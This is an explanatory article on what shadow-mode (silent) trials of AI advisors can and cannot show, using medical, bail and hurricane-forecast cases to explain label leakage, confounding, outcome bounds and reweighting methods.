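# Can shadow-mode trials show that an AI advisor beats human decision makers?

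## What a shadow-mode trial records

Shadow mode is a way of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system on live cases without letting it affect them. The system records a recommendation for each case as it arrives, and the people responsible for the decision decide as usual without seeing it. Medical researchers mostly call this a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, also list the names silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation. The carmaker Tesla uses "shadow mode" for driving software that works out what it would do while a person drives.

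Shadow mode is appealing because a bad recommendation does no harm if nobody sees it. Once the log has built up, its owners usually want to know not only whether the software runs but also whether the AI would have decided better than the people did. How well they can answer that from the log depends on what it contains, and even more on the kind of task.

Each entry should record the features of the case as they stood when the human decided, the AI's recommendation, the human's action, and the outcome. If the AI produces a risk score, such as 0.4, someone has to decide before the outcomes come in which scores count as a recommendation to operate. Otherwise the analyst can pick whichever threshold makes the AI look best. The entry should therefore include the action the AI recommended, the score behind it, and the software version. The human's action needs a time and, where privacy rules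 allow, a code for the person who took it, because two doctors may treat the same patient differently and a later analysis can use that variation. The outcome needs a date and a definition that the trial's designers wrote down in advance.

Comparing the AI's recommendation with the human's action in each case gives the rate of agreement, which is the share of cases in which the two match. In studies of tumour boards, the panels of specialists who choose cancer treatments, the term for this is concordance. In the other cases, called disagreement cases, the AI would have acted differently from the human.

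### What silent trials find out

Silent trials are good at catching software that worked in the laboratory but fails in the clinic. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such case at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that often goes away by itself but sometimes needs surgery. It used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would lead to an operation.

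They measured the model mainly by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that went on to surgery than to a randomly chosen one that did not. A model that always ranks such pairs correctly has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

The model reached an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which the researchers had set aside for testing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients while the clinical team worked without seeing its predictions. Its AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

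Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51, barely better than chance. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and when the team converted the new images to JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial on further patients. None of this testing changed any child's care. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, comment that reviewing the differences between the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved time and resources. That seems fair, though people easily forget to check file formats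 in such a review.

However, the AUC of 0.91 measures how well the model predicted surgery, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child ended up having surgery. They list this as a limitation, since surgery depends partly on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and the guidelines of the day. The human's action and the outcome were therefore the same item in the log. A model can score a perfect 1 on such a log only by ranking every child who had surgery above every child who did not. If it were better than the surgeons at judging who needed surgery, and gave low scores to children who had unnecessary operations, its AUC would fall.

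*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, the preprint of a review published in *Nature Health* in 2026, searched for work from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles and included 75. The great majority of these reported AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer reported checking the AI's output against the clinical truth on the spot, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also used inconsistent terminology. An AUC does not account for the clinician's own decision unless, as in Toronto, that decision is also used as the outcome. A trial that reports only such figures is therefore little evidence of whether the AI or the clinician was better.

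No formal guidelines for silent trials existed when the review came out, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international consortium, Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), is writing some. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool. The consortium says it wants trials to examine local fairness, workflow, data security and the choice of risk thresholds, as well as accuracy. A silent trial can examine all of these without knowing what would have happened if doctors had followed the AI.

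### Why the inputs must stay frozen

The features in the log have to be the ones available at the moment of decision. Including later information can make a useless model look excellent, as the history of the Epic sepsis model shows.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American maker of medical-record software, released a model that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis from the record every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined its scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay and calculated the AUC three times, changing only the moment at which they stopped the clock:

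| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before the first sign that clinicians were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 |

The signs in the last row were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. So for most of these patients, a clinician had already acted on a suspicion of sepsis and left traces of it in the record that the model used. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the inputs. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's data encoded the clinicians' own suspicion, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI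 tool for early sepsis detection*. Some of the fall may also occur because any model has less data at an earlier hour. Still, 0.47 is no better than chance, and an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is of little use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the same version gave a median warning of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

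A shadow-mode trial should store a copy of the AI's inputs at the moment of each decision, rather than rebuild them later from a record that people have kept editing. If the software read each patient's record at midnight, to reduce the load on the hospital's computers, and analysts compared its advice with what the doctors did the previous afternoon, the AI would agree with the doctors very often because the record would already show what they had decided.

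The analyst also has to choose a cut-off after which the model's scores are dropped, and this choice can change the model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that dropping every score after the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC under one common definition of sepsis, while dropping every score after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. If the log records the time of every order, the analyst can try each cut-off.

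The number of entries recorded per patient also affects the measured accuracy. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version of Epic's model in 31,951 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Clinicians can't know when they see a score whether it will be the highest of the stay, so the 0.86 doesn't reflect the decisions they actually face. It is therefore safer for a shadow-mode trial to record one entry per decision.

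Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, though more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, they found AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90, barely lower than without that restriction. The old model ran silently in the background during the study, while the new one sent real alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders form part of the study's definition of sepsis, the alert then counts as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change much after the switch, which is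 some reassurance. They write that silent testing of both models would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on them for care.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Even with a perfect log, showing that the AI would have decided better than the human requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under the AI's decision. Statisticians describe this comparison using potential outcomes. A case has one potential outcome for each action that someone might take, such as how a patient would fare with surgery and how the same patient would fare without it. Both outcomes are defined before anyone decides, but only the one that follows from the decision can ever be observed.

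In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) distinguish three decision systems that people easily confuse: the human alone; the AI alone, with its recommendation carried out in every case; and the human with AI, where a person sees the recommendation and then decides. Shadow mode records the first directly, since the humans work unaided. It also records what the AI alone would have done, but not all of the outcomes that would have followed. It records nothing about the human with AI, because nobody in the trial sees any advice.

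The court data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed make this concrete. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which releases the arrested person without a deposit, and cash bail. An algorithm that combined scores for the risk of missed court dates and new crimes with local rules recommended one or the other. The researchers chose at random the cases in which the judge received this information. The cases in which the judge did not receive it amount to a small shadow-mode log, with 943 entries:

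| Judge | Algorithm | Cases | Conduct after release on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Seen |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | Seen |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Not seen |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Not seen |

The judge and the algorithm agreed in 659 of the 943 cases, or 69.9%. Those cases can't show which of them decides better, because the same decision would have led to the same outcome. Any difference in their results must come from the 284 cases where they disagreed. In 195 of these the judge was more lenient, and the record shows whether the released person later missed court or committed a crime. In the other 89 the judge required cash bail. The algorithm might have spared some of these people needless bail, but the record can't show how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

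When the judge saw the recommendations, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) to 75.5%, so the judge still went against the advice about a quarter of the time. A court that gave its judges the algorithm's recommendations would get decisions like these, not the algorithm's own. Even a sound finding that the AI alone beats the human alone would therefore not show that giving the AI's advice to the human helps.

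### Three kinds of task

How much information about outcomes is missing depends on the task. In forecasting tasks, everyone sees the outcome, and no decision affects it. In selective-label tasks, only some decisions reveal the outcome. In treatment tasks, the action changes the outcome.

Weather forecasting is a simple case because the forecasts don't affect the weather. A log of them shows directly who was more accurate. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's AI model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the 2026 season up to September 6. DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts of the storms' tracks by as much as 30% at five days, and was about level on intensity.

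Even here a fair comparison takes some care, and the Center's rules are a good model for anyone who keeps a log. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for the 2025 season. The Center compares forecasts only over an identical set of forecast cycles. DeepMind's model was not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms of that year, so the comparison leaves those storms out for everyone. The Center also counts only guidance that a forecaster could have had in time, which is the same discipline as freezing a patient's record. If a model run finishes an hour after the official forecast goes out, the Center uses an adjusted version of the previous run instead, however accurate the late run is.

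Then there is difficulty. Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the Center measures each forecast against a crude baseline that knows only the storm's present state and how past storms behaved:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Atlantic storms in 2025 were unusually hard to predict. At the longer lead times, the official intensity errors were 40 to 50% larger than the five-year average, but the baseline's errors were up to 90% larger than usual. The forecasters' skill relative to the baseline stayed close to its record high. Hospitals and courts rarely have such a baseline for measuring how hard a case was.

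The hurricane result has two limits. The Center began using AI models in its live operations in 2025, so the result compares AI alone with humans using AI, and doesn't show how forecasters without any AI would have done. Accuracy is also not the forecasters' only aim. They deliberately give up some of it for consistency, because officials deciding on an evacuation cannot act on a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much lower track error overall, but its predictions shifted more from one forecast to the next, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had homed in on the track sooner. The log shows which forecast was closer to the storm's path, but not whether evacuations based on DeepMind's forecasts would have gone better,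 because evacuations, unlike forecasts, change what happens to people.

Bail and biopsy decisions are the standard examples of selective-label tasks. A biopsy reveals whether a lump is cancer, and without one the doctor may not find out for years, if ever. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that when a judge refuses bail, we can't observe what the person would have done if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that all methods for filling in the missing outcomes rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

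A shadow-mode log contains a biopsy result only if the doctor ordered the biopsy, so one can check the cases where the AI would have skipped a biopsy but not those where it would have added one. The log can therefore show that an AI would have avoided unnecessary tests much more easily than it can show that the AI would have caught what doctors miss, which is often the reason for buying it. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in cardiology. AI can look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test, but the diagnosis is confirmed only in patients whom a doctor also chose to send for an echocardiogram, an expensive scan. The disease may be less common among everyone else, so the share of the model's alarms that prove correct may be different for them.

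Treatment tasks pose a harder problem, because the decision changes the outcome. A tumour is present whether or not anyone looks for it, but a patient's survival depends on what the doctors give, and a collision depends on whether the driver brakes. Suppose the AI would have given a drug that the doctor withheld, and the patient died. The drug might have saved the patient, made no difference, or brought death sooner, and no later test can reveal which. Bail is a borderline case. If having money at stake makes people turn up in court, then cash bail changes conduct as well as hiding it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by judging every decision against conduct on a signature bond. Joshi and colleagues conclude that an AI that changes decisions is an intervention on the patient, and that measuring its effect is a causal problem, which a good AUC does not solve. A log of biopsies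 or bail hearings resolves some of the disagreement cases, but a log of treatments lacks the outcome of the AI's choice in every disagreement case, because nobody acted on that choice.

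## Why good outcomes after agreement do not show a better advisor

A hospital with a finished log of treatment decisions can easily compare outcomes for patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI recommended with outcomes for patients whose doctors did something else. If patients did better after agreement, that alone would not show that the AI gives good advice or that doctors should follow it more often.

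Researchers have published this comparison for AI advice on drug doses in sepsis and for Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers 235 patients with gastric cancer in Qingdao, China. A tumour board had already chosen their treatment, and two doctors who did not know its choice entered the records into Watson. A case counted as concordant if Watson recommended the board's treatment or listed it for consideration. Average survival was 30.0 months after concordant decisions and 16.4 months after the others.

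Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, did the same for 175 patients in Wenzhou. They estimated that the risk of death was about 2.8 times as high after non-concordant decisions as after concordant ones. Survival was also better where Watson had recommended the treatment than where it had advised against it. They wrote that this "to some extent proved the effectiveness" of the system, but it did not, as a small invented example shows.

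### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital runs an AI in shadow mode on 1,000 patients, each of whom can have one of two treatments. It grades every patient as easy or hard from features in the record, such as age and test results, and it counts deaths within 90 days. The finished log looks like this:

| Patients | Doctors and AI | Cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Agreed | 760 | 38 | 5% |
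| Easy | Disagreed | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Hard | Agreed | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Hard | Disagreed | 120 | 36 | 30% |

Overall, 62 of the 840 patients whose doctors agreed with the AI died (7.4%), compared with 38 of the 160 whose doctors disagreed with it (23.8%). The company selling the AI could truthfully report that patients were three times as likely to die when their doctors went against its advice.

Patients can do better when their doctors agree with the AI even if the AI's advice is worthless. The doctors and the AI agreed on 95% of the easy patients but only 40% of the hard ones. Hard patients therefore make up about a tenth of the agreement cases and three quarters of the disagreement cases, and they die more often whoever chooses the treatment. This is confounding by difficulty, because hard cases produce both more disagreement and worse outcomes. A program that recommended the standard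 treatment for everybody could produce the same pattern if doctors give routine patients the standard treatment and try something else mainly when a patient is doing badly.

The Watson studies show the same pattern, with less agreement on more advanced cancers. In Wenzhou, Watson and the tumour board agreed on 87.5% of patients with stage I cancer, 75.3% at stage II, 55.2% at stage III and 47.1% at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. The Qingdao figures were similar, at 77%, 74%, 52.5% and 48%. Among Wenzhou patients with a recorded stage, about a third of those on whom Watson and the board agreed had stage III or IV cancer, compared with more than 60% of those on whom they disagreed.

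Both teams used regression models and concluded that concordance predicted survival independently of other factors. For the gastric cancer patients, the association remained after adjustment for stage. But stage is only part of what makes a case difficult. Mao and colleagues mention patients with advanced disease who could not afford chemotherapy after surgery and either chose something cheaper or gave up treatment. Watson did not consider their income.

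In Qingdao, 55 of the 107 non-concordant patients had received SOX, a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson could not recommend. Tian and colleagues consider SOX a reasonable alternative to a combination that Watson did offer, with similar safety and effectiveness. If they are right, following Watson would have made little difference to about half of the non-concordant patients, and the survival gap of more than 13 months must be largely due to something other than whether doctors followed Watson.

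### What the comparison should be

The quantity of interest is the difference between two policy values. A policy value is the average outcome if one decision rule, the AI's or the doctors', decided every case. In the example it is a mortality rate, so lower is better. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, split the value of an algorithm into two parts:

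AI's value = (share of agreement cases × average outcome in them) + (share of disagreement cases × average outcome of the AI's action in them)

The log contains everything in the first bracket, but not the average outcome in the second. The doctors' value splits in the same way:

Doctors' value = (share of agreement cases × average outcome in them) + (share of disagreement cases × average outcome of the doctors' action in them)

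The first bracket is identical in both lines, since in agreement cases the two actions are the same. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

AI's value − doctors' value = share of disagreement cases × average difference, within those cases, between the outcome of the AI's action and the outcome of the doctors' action

The outcomes of cases where the AI and the doctors agreed do not affect the comparison between them. The 7.4% mortality after agreement in the example looked like the number most favourable to the AI, but it could have been 1% or 50% without making either the AI or the doctors the better decision maker.

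The agreement rate does limit how much outcomes can differ. If the AI and the doctors agree in 99% of cases, their mortality rates can't differ by more than one percentage point, however badly one of them does in the remaining 1%. High agreement means that replacing one with the other would change little, but it doesn't show whether that small change would be for the better.

The subtraction is valid only if a patient's outcome depends on which treatment they get, not on who chose it, and if one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The second condition can fail in a crowded hospital. If the AI sent many more patients to intensive care, the unit might run out of beds, and some patients who everyone agreed should go there would lose their beds.

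### What the log leaves out

An invented example can include what a real log lacks, the outcomes under the AI's treatment. Suppose that, among the disagreement patients, 2 of the 40 easy ones would have died with that treatment, the same number as did die, and 48 of the 120 hard ones would have died instead of 36.

| Disagreement cases | Cases | Deaths with the doctors' treatment | Deaths with the AI's treatment (hidden) |
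|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | 120 | 36 | 48 |

Adding the 62 deaths after agreement gives 112 deaths under the AI and 100 under the doctors, so mortality would have been 11.2% instead of 10.0%. The formula gives the same answer. The AI and the doctors disagreed in 16% of cases, and mortality in those cases would have been 31.25% with the AI's treatment against 23.75% with the doctors'. The difference of 7.5 percentage points, multiplied by 0.16, is 1.2 points. Following the AI would have led to 12 more deaths per thousand patients, even though patients did far better when the doctors agreed with it.

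Hard cases attract disagreement, so a careful analyst would compare easy patients with easy patients and hard with hard. The apparent advantage of agreement then disappears, since 5% of easy patients and 30% of hard patients died whether or not the AI and the doctors agreed. An analyst who concluded from this that the AI is exactly as good as the doctors would have a better answer than the vendor's, but would still be off by 12 deaths.

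The comparison goes wrong because the hard patients differ in ways the record doesn't capture. Suppose the AI would have operated on all 200 of them. The doctors saw at the bedside that 120 were too frail for surgery and gave them drugs instead. Of these, 30% died, but 40% would have died with surgery. The other 80 were sturdier and had the operation, and 30% of them died too. The two rates match only because the doctors' choice lowered the frail patients' risk to that of the sturdier ones. The death rate among sturdier patients after surgery is therefore a poor guide to how the frail ones would have fared with it.

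The analyst's method assumes ignorability, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, those that received one action are like those that received the other. Jung and colleagues call this a strong assumption in many situations. Their data described each of 165,055 bail cases with 64 features, none of which recorded how the defendant came across in court. A judge may well release people who seem responsible, and such people may also be more likely to return for trial. Reweighting the agreement cases to resemble the whole population relies on the same assumption.

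The hidden column could also favour the AI. If the doctors avoided surgery out of habit, and only 24 of the 120 hard patients would have died with it, the AI's mortality would be 8.8%, and it would have saved 12 lives per thousand. The log would be the same as before, so no analysis of the log alone can distinguish a hospital where the AI would save 12 lives per thousand from one where it would cause 12 more deaths. The analyst also needs either an assumption about why doctors depart from the AI or new data.

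### Bounds without assumptions

We can still calculate a range for the AI's mortality. The 62 deaths after agreement would have happened under the AI as well. Of the 160 patients for whom the AI and the doctors disagreed, anywhere from none to all could have died with the AI's treatment. The AI's mortality therefore lies between 6.2% and 22.2%. These limits are called bounds, and calculating them is called partial identification. Compared with the doctors' 10.0% mortality, the AI might have led to up to 38 fewer deaths per thousand patients or up to 122 more.

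The range is 16 percentage points wide, equal to the share of disagreement cases. Collecting more data doesn't narrow it. A log of 100,000 patients in the same proportions would give the same bounds, with less sampling error.

For a treatment with a yes-or-no outcome such as death, bounds of this kind can't show which decision maker is better. Everyone who died after a disagreement could have lived with the AI's treatment, and everyone who lived could have died with it. The bounds can rule out one decision maker being better only if all of the disagreement patients died or none did, and even then the two could be tied. To learn more without assumptions, the hospital would have to follow the AI's choice in some of these cases, for example ones picked at random.

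Bounds can still settle some questions about the size of a difference in mortality. If the vendor promised to cut this hospital's mortality from 10% to 5%, the hospital could use the log to refute the claim, because the AI could not have got mortality below 6.2%. If a hospital would accept an AI up to two percentage points worse than its doctors, it could approve one that disagreed with them in fewer than 2% of cases. It would have to allow for sampling error, but it would not need to know any of the missing outcomes.

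Assumptions about the missing outcomes narrow the range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, discussed below, offers a middle way between assuming nothing about those outcomes and assuming they match the recorded ones. An analyst can set a limit on how far the two may differ, on average, among cases with the same recorded features, but the limit is hard to justify.

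### Selective labels

Bounds are more useful in selective-label tasks, where one of the two actions reveals the outcome of interest. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes advising a company that made very small loans. Loan officers approved or refused each application, and the company wanted to know whether an algorithm could do better. As with biopsies, the records included outcomes for approved loans that the algorithm would have refused, but not for refused applications that it would have approved.

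*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) expresses this in a short formula:

recorded outcome = decision × true outcome

For loans, the decision is 1 if the officer approves the applicant and 0 if not, and the true outcome is 1 if the applicant would default. A refused applicant therefore gets a recorded outcome of 0, the same as an applicant who repaid. An analyst who ignores the decisions will count every refused applicant as a good borrower.

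Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes can overstate an algorithm's performance where it matters most. In the Dane County bail hearings, for example, an accuracy figure based on the 705 people whom the judge released on a signature bond would include all 195 cases in which the algorithm was harsher than the judge and none of the 89 in which it was more lenient. The figure would therefore not count any mistake the algorithm would make by releasing someone the judge had not.

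The same data show how bounds can sometimes settle whether the algorithm or the judge did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of decision as errors: cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Under the disagreement formula, only 284 cases affect the comparison. In the 195 where the algorithm was harsher, the judge was right about each person who behaved well and the algorithm was right about each person who did not. We don't know who was right in the other 89, but at best the algorithm was right in all of them.

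Suppose that 143 of the 195 people behaved well and 52 did not. The algorithm then made 91 more errors than the judge in these cases. Even if it was right about all 89 of the others, it would still have made two more errors than the judge. If more than 142 of the 195 people (73%) behaved well, then the algorithm was worse in this set of cases, and showing this requires no assumption about what the judge saw in the courtroom.

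Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this calculation that also accounts for sampling error. They found that the algorithm alone made significantly more errors than the judge, both for missed court dates and for new violent crimes. It was especially prone to imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well without it. They also tested a large language model, which did worse than the judge too. No court had used it, but they could compute its recommendations afterwards from the stored case information. The test dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

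This result depends on how the court weighs the two errors. If it considers needless cash bail only half as bad as a wrong release, at least 160 of the 195 people would have to behave well before the bounds ruled out the algorithm. A court can't learn from a log how much a missed hearing matters compared with making someone find money for bail or stay in jail. The people running the trial should choose the weights before they see the outcomes, for the same reason they should fix the AI's threshold in advance.

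An analyst can also make the bounds much too wide by finding separate ranges for the judge's error rate and the algorithm's, then comparing the two. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that it is better to bound the difference between the two error rates directly.

In Dane County, the 149 cases in which the judge and the algorithm both chose cash bail make both error rates uncertain. They can't affect the comparison, though, because the two were either both right or both wrong about each person. If a range is calculated separately for each error rate, the difference between the rates is uncertain by 50.5 percentage points. The 149 cases should cancel out, which reduces the uncertainty to 18.9 points, all of it from the 89 people whom only the algorithm would have released. Guerdan and colleagues found that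 canceling such cases sometimes makes an inconclusive comparison conclusive.

Data from a second group of decision makers can narrow the range further. If some loan officers are more lenient than others and applications reach them at random, the lenient officers' records show outcomes for the kind of applicant strict officers refuse. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the two halves of their trial, with and without the algorithm's advice, in the same way. D'Amour explains that an analyst can't simply add the two sets of records together, because nobody knows how many of the same people both groups would have approved. The identity codes in a shadow-mode log let an analyst find out which decision makers are lenient.

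### The dispute over a sepsis alert

A prominent study of a sepsis alert system relied on a comparison much like the one between agreement and disagreement cases. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, searches hospital records for signs of sepsis and alerts the staff. Clinicians saw the alerts and could confirm them, so the system was not in shadow mode. Its developers published results from five hospitals in *Nature Medicine* in July 2022, covering 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients but not for the other 2,657.

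*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients with a prompt confirmation, after adjustment for differences between the groups, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The developers wanted large randomised trials to confirm the finding. Medical Xpress' *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022) nevertheless presented the link as causal, reporting that patients were "20% less likely to die of sepsis because" of the new system.

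All 6,877 patients had an alert, and the study compared those whose clinicians quickly confirmed it with those whose clinicians did not. It had no comparison group without TREWS. A clinician who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert at once, and would probably treat the patient quickly even without it. If the symptoms are confusing or the ward is overwhelmed, confirmation and treatment may both come late.

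Among patients with a prompt confirmation, 75% had a blood lactate level above 2 mmol/L, a warning sign in sepsis, compared with 61% of the others. By this measure, the patients who did better were sicker. They may have been easier to diagnose because they were sicker, and adjusting for severity does not fully account for how obvious an illness is.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested whether such a comparison could make a useless alert look as if it saved lives. In records of more than 650,000 emergency visits at two health systems, they replaced TREWS with coin flips. Starting when a patient arrived, a computer flipped a coin repeatedly and issued an alert at the first head, so the timing had nothing to do with the patient's condition. To simulate the clinicians' response, they randomly assigned 60% of the patients who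 already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L to the "prompt" response group, and they put everyone else in the comparison group.

The alert was simulated on a computer years later, so it could not have helped any patient or changed total deaths in the two hospitals, yet it appeared to save lives. In the first health system, 3.3% of the "prompt" group died, against 6.4% of the comparison group, and in the second 3.6% died, against 5.1%. The gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and several measures of severity. It disappeared only when Nemati and colleagues adjusted for whether a lactate result existed at all. Doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis, so having a result was a sign that someone was already attending to the problem.

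The figure of 650,000 visits overstates the size of the exercise, because the comparison involved about 11,000 patients with sepsis. Two of the critics, Shamim Nemati and Supreeth Shashikumar, declared a competing interest as co-founders of Healcisio, a start-up from the University of California San Diego. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, and anyone with similar records can do so by repeating the coin flips.

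Three of the TREWS researchers replied a month later. One of them, Suchi Saria, lists the company Bayesian Health among her affiliations, so neither side was free of commercial ties. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, object that clinicians would ignore an alert that went off at random, and that the critics offered no evidence that real clinicians respond as their simulation assumed. They also checked how often clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for suspected sepsis in the 24 hours before the alert:

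| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Intravenous fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The differences are in the direction the critics predicted but much smaller than in the simulation, where every patient in the "prompt" group had a lactate result. Adams and colleagues then repeated their analysis, adding these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was. The reduction in mortality shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

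The reply answers the strongest claim against the study well. If the mere presence of a lactate order explained the whole result, as it did with the coin flips, the new adjustment should have removed that result. But the table also weakens the causal reading. For 70% of the patients with a prompt confirmation, somebody had ordered a blood culture before the alert arrived, so the staff probably already suspected infection.

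The orders also only partly show what the clinicians thought. A doctor who orders a lactate test as a precaution and one who is nearly certain of sepsis leave the same entry in the record, but the second is more likely both to confirm the alert and to give antibiotics quickly. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician's level of suspicion "cannot be directly measured". Adjusting for a few rough signs of it reduced the estimate by about a sixth, and a perfect measure might have reduced it a little more or removed it altogether. The study is decent evidence that patients whose clinicians respond promptly do better, but much weaker evidence that TREWS is the reason.

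The causal claim about TREWS has nonetheless persisted. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, says that a trial of TREWS "showed reduced sepsis mortality". The August 2026 review is more cautious, noting that confounding remains possible because nobody randomised how the clinicians responded.

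## Estimating the advisor's results by reweighting the cases of agreement

When the AI and a hospital's doctors choose different treatments for a patient, the hospital can't see how the patient would have fared with the AI's choice. But it has usually given that treatment to other patients with very similar records. Off-policy evaluation uses those patients' outcomes to estimate the AI's policy value. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how to learn sequences of decisions. Researchers in that field call a decision rule a policy, and an evaluation is off-policy when its data come from a different rule than the one they want to judge. Shadow-mode trials fit this description because they use data from human decisions to judge the AI's rule.

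Joshi and colleagues want developers of medical AI to do this reweighting as well as a silent trial before they go on to a randomised one. They note that the methods are still largely unknown in the field. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) traces the statistics to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and by Rosenbaum and Rubin in 1983.

### Inverse propensity weighting

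Pollsters who reach only half as many young people as they should can count each young person's answer twice. Inverse propensity weighting corrects the agreement cases in a similar way. The propensity is the probability that the human takes a given action in cases with the same recorded features. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, the doctors chose the AI's treatment for 760 of the 800 easy patients, a propensity of 0.95, and for 80 of the 200 hard patients, a propensity of 0.40. Hard patients are therefore underrepresented among the agreement cases, so each one gets more weight.

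The general formula gives every case in the log a weight:

weight = probability that the AI recommends the action taken / probability that the human takes it

AI's estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) over all cases / number of cases

Most advisors give one definite recommendation per case. The top of the fraction is then 1 if the human did what the AI recommended and 0 if not, so every disagreement case drops out and the formula becomes:

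AI's estimated value = sum of (outcome / propensity) over the agreement cases / number of cases

The estimate is a reweighted average of the outcomes in the cases of agreement, the same outcomes that produced the misleading 7.4% mortality. It uses the cases of disagreement only to measure how rare agreement was.

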